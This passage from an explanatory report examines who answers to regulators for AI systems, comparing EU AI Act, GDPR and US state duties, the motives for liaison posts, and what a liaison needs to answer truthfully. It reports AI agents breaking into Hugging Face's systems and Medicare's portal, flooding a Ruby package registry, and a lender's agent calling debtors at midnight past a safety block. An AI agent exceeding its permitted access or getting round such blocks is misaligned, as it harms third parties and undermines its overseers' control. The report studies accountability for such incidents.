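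*Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a copy of the legal text on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets a similar duty for makers of general-purpose models. Their representatives deal mainly with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The representatives too must end the mandate and give their reasons if the provider breaks the rules, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

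The data protection officer is a more familiar contact. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required many organisations to have one since 2018. Article 37 applies this requirement to public authorities and to organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records. A company whose AI agents track millions of customers' behaviour would probably need one. Article 39 requires the officer to cooperate with the data protection authority and act as its "contact point" on questions about processing personal data.

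The officer may be an employee or work under a service contract. European regulators' guidance accepts an organisation as the contractor, though it recommends naming one individual as the lead contact.

Article 38 protects the officer better than any other liaison described here. The employer may not tell her how to carry out her tasks, and may not dismiss or penalise her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer must also give her the resources she needs and access to the data and the operations that use it. A data protection officer would at least have had a legal right to look for herself, while the lender's liaison had to ask engineers.

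Because she must be independent, the officer may hold other duties only if they create no conflict of interests. In the *X-FAB Dresden* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict can arise when those duties involve deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. An officer who decided what an AI agent could collect about customers would later have to check her own decision. She can advise on the agent and answer questions about it, but she probably shouldn't approve its purpose. The GDPR protects the officer from dismissal for doing her job, but the AI Act gives no such protection to overseers who use the power it gives them over a system.

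When an organisation breaks the GDPR, authorities can fine the organisation, but the GDPR provides no fine for its data protection officer. If she misses something, her employer may think less of her.

### Duties to answer, whoever does it

A provider of high-risk AI must also have a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the system to cover "the handling of communication with national competent authorities", which is much of what a liaison does, but it doesn't require a liaison. A provider could probably meet this requirement with a shared mailbox, a written procedure for answering it and a rota. The email that OpenAI sent to Services Australia with no person's name at the bottom might have come from such an arrangement.

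The provider does have to write down who is responsible for what, because Article 17 requires "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". An inspector could ask for this document and find out who was supposed to answer letters. But the provider can spread the task over five people or change the names every month, as long as it keeps the document up to date. Smaller companies can do this in less detail, and banks can mostly rely on the governance rules they already follow.

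The Act doesn't require these people to know much about AI either. Originally, companies had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Under the 2026 amendment, companies need only take measures to support its development and need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Anthropic could therefore lawfully hire someone without a technical background for its compliance post in Dublin.

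The same amendment made answering more serious for the largest AI companies. It put the AI Office in charge of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and of most systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, which would presumably include ChatGPT and Claude. The European Parliament and Council gave the Office two ways to request information. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, its answer must be correct and not misleading. The Office can also issue a formal decision, which obliges the company to reply and must warn it about fines for incomplete answers as well as incorrect or misleading ones. After a formal decision, a reply that accurately described one AI agent but left out another would be hard to defend.

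During an inspection, officials may enter the company's premises, copy its records and seek oral or written explanations from its staff. Even if the company has hired a skilled liaison, the officials can instead question the engineer who changed the retry settings and record his answers. If staff don't answer correctly or completely in an inspection that the Office has formally ordered, the company may be fined up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for every day until they do. AI labs won't want an engineer to improvise with that at stake, so these powers could well give liaisons more work, mostly in preparing other people.

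Sometimes a company must report to the authorities without being asked. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't specify who must decide whether an event meets this definition.

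The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows how hard this can be. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only category of reportable incident that plausibly fits is harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, and it has not said whether it reported the intrusion into Medicare's portal. A liaison who advises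 against reporting such an incident may be right about the law, and the regulator may never learn that the incident happened.

### What American laws ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents, but a report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The state's justice department does have general powers to investigate.

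Many incidents won't need a report. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model needs one only if it leads to death or injury. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to make companies report more kinds of incident, preserve the evidence for five years, and produce records and testimony when the state demands them. A person would have to testify, but companies still wouldn't need a permanent post for this. In Executive Order N-9-26, the governor told state officials to recommend changes to the reporting rules, including a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report.

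SB 53 requires developers releasing a new model to publish a way for a "natural person" to communicate with them, but leaves open who or what replies. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's models. The state can seek up to $1 million from the developer for each violation. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, possibly including a compliance officer, have some protection against retaliation if they report a danger.

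New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts similar duties on developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Audits probably create steadier work for a liaison than incident reports do, because auditors come back every year and ask about controls that haven't failed. But none of these state laws seems to require a named person to deal with the auditor.

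Two California bills focus more on the people who check AI companies. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill specifies who should represent a developer before the auditor.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A board committee is made up of people, so the accord goes further than SB 53 in this one respect. But no court can enforce it, and directors who meet a few times a year will need somebody else to find out what the agents did.

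### The duties compared

| Duty | Who may fill it | Powers guaranteed | Penalty on the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing a high-risk system (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Human beings only | To disregard or reverse its output and to stop it | None in the Act |
| Senior manager (UK finance) | A human being with a regulator's approval | None over any particular system | Fine or ban, if they failed to take reasonable steps |
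| Certified responsibility for a trading algorithm (UK finance) | A human being whom the firm certifies every year | None | Fine or ban for breaking the conduct rules |
| Authorised representative (AI Act, Articles 22 and 54) | A human being or a company in the EU | To get what it needs from the provider for its tasks | Up to €15 million under Article 22, if the representative is an individual |
| Data protection officer (GDPR, Articles 37 to 39) | An employee or an outside contractor | Access to data, a direct line to top management, protection from dismissal for doing the job | None in the GDPR |
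| Handling communication with authorities (AI Act, Article 17) | Anyone the provider chooses | None | None in the Act |
| Explaining a system during an AI Office inspection (AI Act, Article 75a) | Any staff whom the officials question | None | None in the Act, though the company can be fined |
| Reporting incidents (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | Anyone the developer chooses | None, though SB 53 protects some whistleblowers | None, since the penalties fall on the developer |

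## Why firms create these posts

Most laws on AI let a company choose who answers for its systems, yet some companies advertise specialist posts with salaries of €200,000 or more. They probably have reasons besides the law. A company may want to reassure customers, insurers and auditors, to combine what many engineers know into one account, to send officials somebody they will believe, or to have somebody to blame.

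Companies rarely explain why they created a post, and one that wanted someone to blame would be unlikely to say so. But each motive calls for a different kind of post, so a post's seniority, access to information, authority and pay give some idea of why it exists.

### Four respectable motives

A company that just wants to meet a legal duty will make the post only as senior as the law requires and pay what compliance staff usually earn. It will give a data protection officer a direct line to top management because the GDPR requires it, but it may give the person who handles letters under the AI Act little more than a mailbox. The timing of the hiring is also a clue, because a company with no other motive could have postponed it when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027.

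Customers, insurers and auditors can ask for things that the law doesn't require. A hospital that buys scheduling software may want to know who is responsible for AI risk at the supplier, and an insurer may ask the same before it sets a premium. Auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, check that top management has assigned responsibilities and authority, and they normally return every year. A company that creates the post to satisfy these groups will probably make it mid-level, with a reassuring title. Its holder needs policies and test records more than raw logs, and the authority to make other departments produce evidence on time. The company can work out her value from the contracts it would lose without her. If customers check only that the post exists, though, the company can satisfy them by appointing someone in name only.

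Coordination matters most when no single engineer knows all the facts. At the lender whose agent phoned debtors at midnight, two engineers each knew half of them. If the regulator had spoken to the engineers separately, it would have heard two honest accounts that contradicted each other. A liaison who collects the facts and logs what the company has told people can prevent this. She needs wide access and enough standing to get replies from busy engineers, but no power over the agent. She might earn about as much as a programme manager. Coordination may not be the only motive, though, and a company that forbids its engineers to speak to regulators except through the liaison may be more interested in controlling the account than in making it consistent.

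A company that wants to be believed needs somebody more senior. Officials deal with the same companies for years, and they may trust a liaison who once corrected an error nobody else had noticed. The company might hire a former regulator and pay her well for her reputation. She would be unwise to risk it on facts she can't check, so she should insist on access to raw records and the right to refuse to send a misleading letter. Jason Kwon's answer about OpenAI's email in Sydney suggests that seniority alone isn't enough.

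### Someone to blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) provides the best-known metaphor for the blame motive. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that a human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame. This can happen by accident or by intention.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", although it also found systemic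 problems. When the accident began, workers were trying to unclog a pipe. Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with that pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how a technical standard can determine in advance who is blamed. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The rules therefore had no category for a bad handover, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

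Elish's most recent case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar risk in hospitals, where a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines and the nurse gets the blame for not catching it.

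People may not blame developers more because an overseer had little choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated drone in ten critical situations. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, depending on their group. Their judgments of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. These were the overseers' own judgments, and the public might judge differently.

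The related term "liability sponge" emphasizes the law more. Elish uses it for operators who fill gaps in accountability, and Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* uses both it and "crumple zone" for the same people. "Crumple zone" adds the idea that something else is protected. A driver who pays a fine is a liability sponge, and she is also a crumple zone if the public still believes the car was faultless.

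Unlike Elish's operators, a "sin eater" knowingly accepts the blame in advance and is paid for it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, suggested the role when The New York Times asked him for a new job that AI would create, according to his post quoted in jmason.ie's *The new position of "sin eater"* (2025). The newspaper's magazine was preparing Robert Capps's 2025 feature on 22 such jobs, many of them concerned with trust, which Capps discusses in AI-Curious' *The New Jobs That AI Might Create*. The name comes from an old custom of Wales and the English border counties, in which a family would pay a poor man to eat bread over a corpse and take on the dead person's sins. Mollick's version is a legal guarantor who can be held culpable when an AI system can't.

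The idea of creating a post to take the blame is older than AI. For his 1984 book, *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, John Braithwaite and his colleagues interviewed 131 drug industry executives in five countries. Two of the Americans had the title "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Two is not many, and it is hard to know how seriously to take this, but it is some evidence that companies have created such posts.

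Elish's cases are weaker evidence that firms create these posts to absorb blame. Her operators were at the controls when the system failed, whereas a liaison usually becomes involved later. Elish thinks that crumple zones tend to form just after a highly publicised accident. Her contrasting case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported them, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Liaisons do much of their work during inquiries like these. Her cases also show that blame falls on people with little control, but they don't show that anyone created those people's jobs for this purpose.

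A liaison is more exposed to blame for her account of the failure. If the lender's liaison had written that the block on late calls passed every test, the regulator might have been angrier about the letter than about the calls. Her managers could then have said she misled everybody, even though she had only repeated what the engineers told her.

### How to tell the motives apart

| Motive | Seniority | Access | Authority | Pay |
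|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | As high as the law demands | What the law guarantees | What the law guarantees | The usual rate for compliance staff |
| Customers, insurers and auditors | Middle, with a reassuring title | Policies and test records | To demand evidence from other departments | Depends on the contracts at stake |
| One voice and one record | Middle | Logs, engineers and past correspondence | Over what the company sends out | Similar to a programme manager's |
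| Being believed | High, perhaps a former regulator | Raw records | To refuse to send a misleading reply | High |
| Blame | High enough to be a plausible culprit | Poor | Little, despite a personal signature | High for the work involved, unless the holder hasn't noticed the risk |

A lack of authority doesn't prove much on its own, because a liaison hired for coordination may also have little. It is more suspicious when the person in the post also faces personal consequences. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that people who answer for an organisation's results need both discretion and a reason to fear punishment. People in moral crumple zones have reason to fear punishment but lack discretion.

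A company that promises from the start to pay for an independent lawyer for its liaison is probably not planning to make her a scapegoat. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Laurent Cohen-Tanugi on Scapegoating in Corporate Crime Cases*, the lawyer Laurent Cohen-Tanugi complains that companies often give an employee under investigation one of their own regular law firms, on a limited budget and without disclosing the conflict of interest.

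Anthropic's compliance officer in Dublin has controls tested and reports to the board, so the post looks like a response to the law and perhaps to auditors. OpenAI's litigation counsel prepares employees to face regulators, which fits a need for coordination better. Neither advertisement suggests that the post was created to give the firm someone to blame, though the phrase "accountable reviewer" would be worrying if Anthropic's officer couldn't check what she reviews.

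### Whether the company escapes liability

Appointing a liaison is a poor way to avoid liability. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, which common-law lawyers call vicarious liability. If the liaison carelessly misleads a customer, the customer can normally sue the company as well as the liaison. If an AI agent causes harm, the company may be liable for running the agent carelessly, and hiring someone to explain the agent afterwards doesn't change that.

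In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page said that passengers couldn't apply after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, most of it damages for negligent misrepresentation. Business Law Today points out that the decision is more of a reminder than a strong precedent, because the tribunal is not a court and the sum was small.

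Air Canada did have someone to answer for the chatbot, the employee who represented the airline in the case. This didn't reduce its liability, though a better prepared person might have helped more. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and it relied on contract terms without supplying them. Honest answers can also cost a firm money. Before the case, another representative had admitted to Moffatt in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words".

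Having a person approve an AI system's decisions probably wouldn't shift responsibility away from the firm either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who must check 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. Under the GDPR, the organisation remains accountable whatever she approves, and her approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. This is still a prediction, because no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and the person who reviews the agent's actions.

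Companies have sometimes avoided liability by blaming an employee. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a British Tesco shop charged customers more for washing powder than its posters promised. The statute gave a company a defence if it had taken proper precautions and the offence was another person's fault. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that the shop's manager was "another person" and found Tesco not guilty. The defence worked because the manager had failed to check the shelves. A company could hardly use it to blame a liaison who started work in June for phone calls made in March.

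The law can also reward a company for having somebody in charge of compliance. American sentencing guidelines allow a lower fine for a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme. Under the guidelines, specific people should run the programme with adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board, so a company that wants the lower fine has to give its compliance officer more resources and power than a scapegoat would have.

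A company may still be punished even where the law makes it easy to punish an individual. WilmerHale's *The Crime of Doing Nothing* explains that selling a contaminated product is a crime under American food and drug law, whatever the defendant knew or intended. Executives can be guilty because they were in charge, which may be why the drug industry had vice-presidents for going to jail. But in one case, a supermarket chain pleaded guilty over rodents in a warehouse, and the Supreme Court upheld its president's conviction as well in *United States v. Park* (1975).

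Creating a post so that someone can take the blame therefore makes more sense as a way to protect the company's reputation than as a way to protect it from damages, since the company can announce that it has dismissed the person responsible. The managers above that person may benefit even more. A British senior manager accused of failing to take reasonable steps can point out that she gave the task to an experienced compliance officer. That defence will be stronger if the officer had the means to do the job, but a manager under pressure may not think that far ahead.

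### The case for naming someone

Naming one person may also make the company behave better. If five people share a mailbox, each can assume that another has checked the facts. A liaison whose name is on the letter has more reason to ask the engineer exactly what the block checks, and everyone else knows whom to tell when the agent changes.

The evidence for this is thin. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the UK's Senior Managers Regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, so they had reason to sound positive. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, finds little evidence that punishing companies deters them, but much stronger evidence for detecting offences and responding with a mix of measures, of which punishment is only one. If individuals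 respond the same way, a liaison will probably do more good where inspectors regularly check her answers than where she faces a large fine that nobody ever imposes. Fear could even make her less useful by encouraging her to write as narrowly as the law allows.

Naming one person also works badly when many people made the decision. Braithwaite and Fisse (1985), in *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime*, drew on interviews with 30 head-office executives to describe how companies hold individuals responsible. One way is "nominated accountability", in which the company designates somebody to answer. They warn that this can be unjust and ineffective when decisions are more or less collective. Decisions about AI agents are often collective. The lender's late calls resulted from the work of two engineers and the compliance department, and punishing the liaison would not have corrected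 that work.

Braithwaite would hold everyone who shares responsibility accountable, including the company, its departments, executives and auditors, mostly without criminal punishment. A liaison could be useful under such a system, because somebody has to find out who did what. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish thinks regulators should ask whether the role a company gives its human operators is reasonable. They could ask the same about a liaison's role.

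### How long each motive lasts

A post that exists only because a statute requires it lasts as long as the statute does. That could be decades, or lawmakers could repeal the statute quickly. Customers and insurers who want such a post can change their minds without any change in the law, for example if they come to prefer automatic reports from the system to meetings with a compliance officer. But they can also keep asking for a person after the law no longer requires one.

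Coordination looks like the motive that automation would weaken most. If software could gather the logs, detect conflicts between two engineers' accounts and keep the company's letters consistent, the company would need far fewer people for this work. Credibility would last longer as a motive if officials kept trusting a person they know more than a well-documented report, though they might come to trust the report more.

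A post created for blame could outlast all of these, because it requires so little of the person holding it. The machine can prepare every answer as long as a person signs it and takes the blame if it is wrong. Aviation history suggests that such arrangements can survive a lot of automation. Elish and Hwang (2015) found in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* that attention stayed on human responsibility even as autopilots replaced human action. American rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now does much of the flying.

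Blame might still move away from individuals. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, so that companies can't avoid responsibility by pointing to an agent's autonomy. A company that had to pay regardless of who made the mistake would gain less from having an individual to blame, though it might still want one to protect its reputation. The public might also start to accept that the machine was at fault. An article on AIhub warns that "autonomous behavior" can seem to explain a failure without identifying anybody responsible. If regulators accepted that explanation, companies would no longer need to pay someone to take the blame.

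Many firms will have several reasons for creating a post, and the balance among them can change while the title stays the same. The lender might hire its liaison to coordinate replies, then buy software that does most of the coordinating, and keep her because the regulator likes to have a named contact. She would still be doing a real job only if she could check and change what the software writes.

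## What a person must know and control to answer truthfully

A liaison who answers a regulator vouches for events she mostly did not see. To do this truthfully, she needs access to the system's records, the ability to understand them, independence from people who gain from a favourable answer, and the authority to have faults repaired. If she lacks any of these, the regulator may not be able to tell her answer from a reliable one.

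Nobody seems to have tested these conditions on liaisons, and most research on oversight concerns operators. The closest published list is in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The guidance takes four conditions from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. An operator must have a technical means to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule them in practice, and "fitting intentions", roughly meaning that she is trying to reduce the risk and has no competing aim.

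The conditions for answering truthfully differ a little for a liaison because she arrives later. Getting information and understanding it are separate problems for her, since she often needs records that another department keeps and only an engineer can read. Although a company can't inspect her intentions, it controls who sets her pay and who edits her letters.

### Access to records

Suppose the lender whose agent phoned debtors at midnight has a better liaison. She is a trained engineer, reports to the board and can order changes to the agent. She lacks only the agent's logs for March, which the lender has deleted. She reads the current code, finds that retries skip the block on late calls, and writes that this caused the calls in March. She is probably right, but her expertise makes the guess sound more certain than it is, because without the logs she can't rule out that somebody has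 changed the agent's instructions since then.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals, which overseers gather until they have enough evidence to act. This is harder when the signals are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. The lender keeps phone records in one system and the agent's logs in another, while a supplier holds the second agent's logs. With permission to open only the first system, the liaison would still lack both agents' logs.

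The records also depend on how the company has divided the work between people and software. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this division using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine can pause and put a question to an outside source, which here is a person. A question is a "real query" only if the answer can change which results are still possible, not counting the option of stopping the machine.

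This gives three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner in a car:

- In "trivial monitoring" there are no real queries. The planner proposes one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it.
- In "endpoint action" there is one real query, at the end. The driver picks from several routes.
- In "involved interaction" there are several, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver and the planner work out together where to go, when to leave and where to stop.

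In the theory's terms, the first is a total function, the second is a many-one reduction of the task to the person, and the third is a Turing reduction.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that these arrangements force a trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. When a person works closely with the machine, every real query reveals something about what the machine was doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But because the person and the machine keep influencing each other, it becomes hard to say whose contribution caused any harm. A single approval at the end makes it easy to identify who approved the result but hard to find out how the machine reached it.

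A regulator will usually want to know who was responsible for a decision and why it was made. If a collections clerk approves the agent's call list once each evening, the liaison can name the clerk but may have little idea why a particular debtor was on the list. If the clerk and the agent exchanged forty messages about the list, she will have plenty of material to explain it, but no one person will be obviously responsible for it.

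Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong, since they argue for it without measuring it. If engineers could rerun the process with one of the clerk's answers changed, they could see how much that answer mattered, though this is harder with language models, whose output can vary from run to run. The person who is easiest to name may not be at fault. A clerk who had one minute to approve 400 calls had very little influence on them, and Chiodo and colleagues warn against making scapegoats of people in her position.

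### Ability to understand them

The liaison might instead have every log but no technical training. She opens the entry for a call at 00.14, sees that the block on late calls returned "pass", and reports that the agent checked the block before ringing. The entry also shows that the check ran at 7.50 p.m., but she doesn't realise that the time matters.

She could ask an engineer or a piece of software to explain the entry, but she would then have to judge the explanation. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians made significantly worse choices. Regulators tend to write about unusual cases, and the EDPS adds that tools for explaining AI mostly clarify routine decisions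 and may not expose a system's weaknesses in unusual ones.

The clinicians may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. A 1999 experiment cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were. Researchers have mostly studied this bias in operators, but a liaison is open to it too when she relies on a monitoring dashboard or an automatic test result.

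*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) complicates this. The experiment compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants first made an identification themselves, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. Automation bias, meaning a switch to a wrong answer because of the advice, occurred 9.0 percent of the time in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. In both groups, people rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

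So a liaison might also ignore a correct warning, for instance by dismissing an alert about midnight calls as a glitch. But the experiment measured only how people respond to advice, right or wrong, not whether they notice a problem when the system raises no alarm, as in the lender's case, with its three months of passed tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A liaison who must file a request with the engineers to check each log entry she doubts will probably check fewer of them.

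For the same reason, she should be cautious with figures that seem to show careful review. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, according to the EDPS. She can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the system was right that often or the officers had stopped thinking about its recommendations.

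Training may help, but a company can't assume that it has worked, as Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026. A company can give its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then record that it has instructed her. To find out whether she can do the job, it would have to test her afterwards, which Laux admits is slow and expensive. A simple test for a liaison could be for an engineer to give her ten log entries, three of which show a known fault, and ask her to find those three.

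### Independence from those who gain

Suppose the liaison has the logs, understands them and can order repairs, but her bonus depends on how much debt the agent recovers. She finds the retry function and has it fixed on Tuesday. On Thursday she writes, truthfully, that the agent does not call after 8 p.m. and that debtors answered 140 late calls in the spring. She leaves out the other 760 attempts, and the regulator never hears about the retries. Her authority to order repairs made the omission easier, because the fault is gone before anybody checks.

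An employee can shade an answer in the company's favor without being told to. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, followed by interviews and workshops. Some professionals received recommendations from one of two AI systems, one of which was designed to reduce bias, and others received none. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests before fairness, whether or not the company had made those interests explicit. They were choosing job candidates and borrowers, though, and a liaison has more to fear from shading an answer, because the regulator may find out.

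Pay is one thing a company can change. Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* points out that employees who are paid for output will give less attention to whether the AI system runs well. The lender could stop counting the amount of debt recovered toward its liaison's bonus at almost no cost.

Laux, as summarised by the EDPS, assumes that overseers may be biased or self-interested and proposes broader safeguards, including fixed terms or rotation for people in supervisory roles and decisions by more than one person. Rotation would be awkward for a liaison. A newcomer has fewer loyalties in the company, but she has no memory of what her predecessor told the regulator two years ago. A second reader might be better. A colleague from another department could read the same logs without seeing her draft, and if their counts of late calls differed, the two would have to settle the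 difference before the letter went out.

Because no employee is fully independent of her employer, the realistic aim is to prevent the people who want the agent to keep running from rewarding her for a favourable answer or rewriting an unfavourable one.

### Authority to have faults repaired

A truthful answer can also require authority, though this is less obvious. A liaison who is asked only what happened in March can tell the truth without having power over anything, much like a witness in court. But regulators also ask what the company has done about it and whether it will happen again.

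A liaison may have the records, understand them and be free to report what she finds, but be unable to get anything fixed. In June she explains the retries to the regulator and adds that the engineers plan to correct them. The engineers then give two product launches priority over the correction. In September the regulator writes again, and she sends another accurate letter about the same fault. Her June statement about the engineers' plans was sincere but has turned out to be worthless. She may also stop looking for faults, since finding them achieves so little.

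The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* draws a similar lesson from leaked documents about Facebook, whose high-quality research on polarisation and extremism was not enough by itself to bring about reform.

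Formal authority may not help either. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to overrule it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Gaube and colleagues therefore ask whether an overseer has the permission, skill and willingness to make a given intervention, and whether the intervention is feasible, given the resources it takes and how often she would have to make it.

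The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, lists a formal power for operators to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem. A liaison could have a narrower power, such as keeping the agent from making evening calls until a new test shows that the block covers retries. She probably shouldn't design the repair, because she would then have to tell the regulator whether her own work was any good and would lose some of her independence.

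### More records than anyone can read

A company could meet all four conditions and still give its liaison an impossible job. Green (2021) criticizes public policy for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machines, stressing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three expect oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide, and that by assuming they can, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

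An experiment Green ran with Yiling Chen in 2019 supports the first point. Participants made decisions from a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. A liaison has advantages over those participants, since she may have weeks to work and can question the engineers. Green's second point applies to her more directly. Laux notes that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and a regulator may be reassured by a liaison who does not really understand the system.

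Green proposes that government agencies justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight, with evidence that the oversight works, and submit that justification for public review and approval before using the algorithm. Lawmakers have not generally required this. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

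A liaison who reads only a sample of records may miss a rare failure. Suppose one record in 1,000 shows a failure, and she reads *n* records chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If she recognises only half the failures she reads, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ. At five minutes a record, the results are as follows.

| Records read | Hours | Chance that the sample contains a failure | Chance of finding one if she recognises half |
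|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 26% | 14% |
| 1,440 | 120 | 76% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 250 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 500 | 99.8% | 95% |

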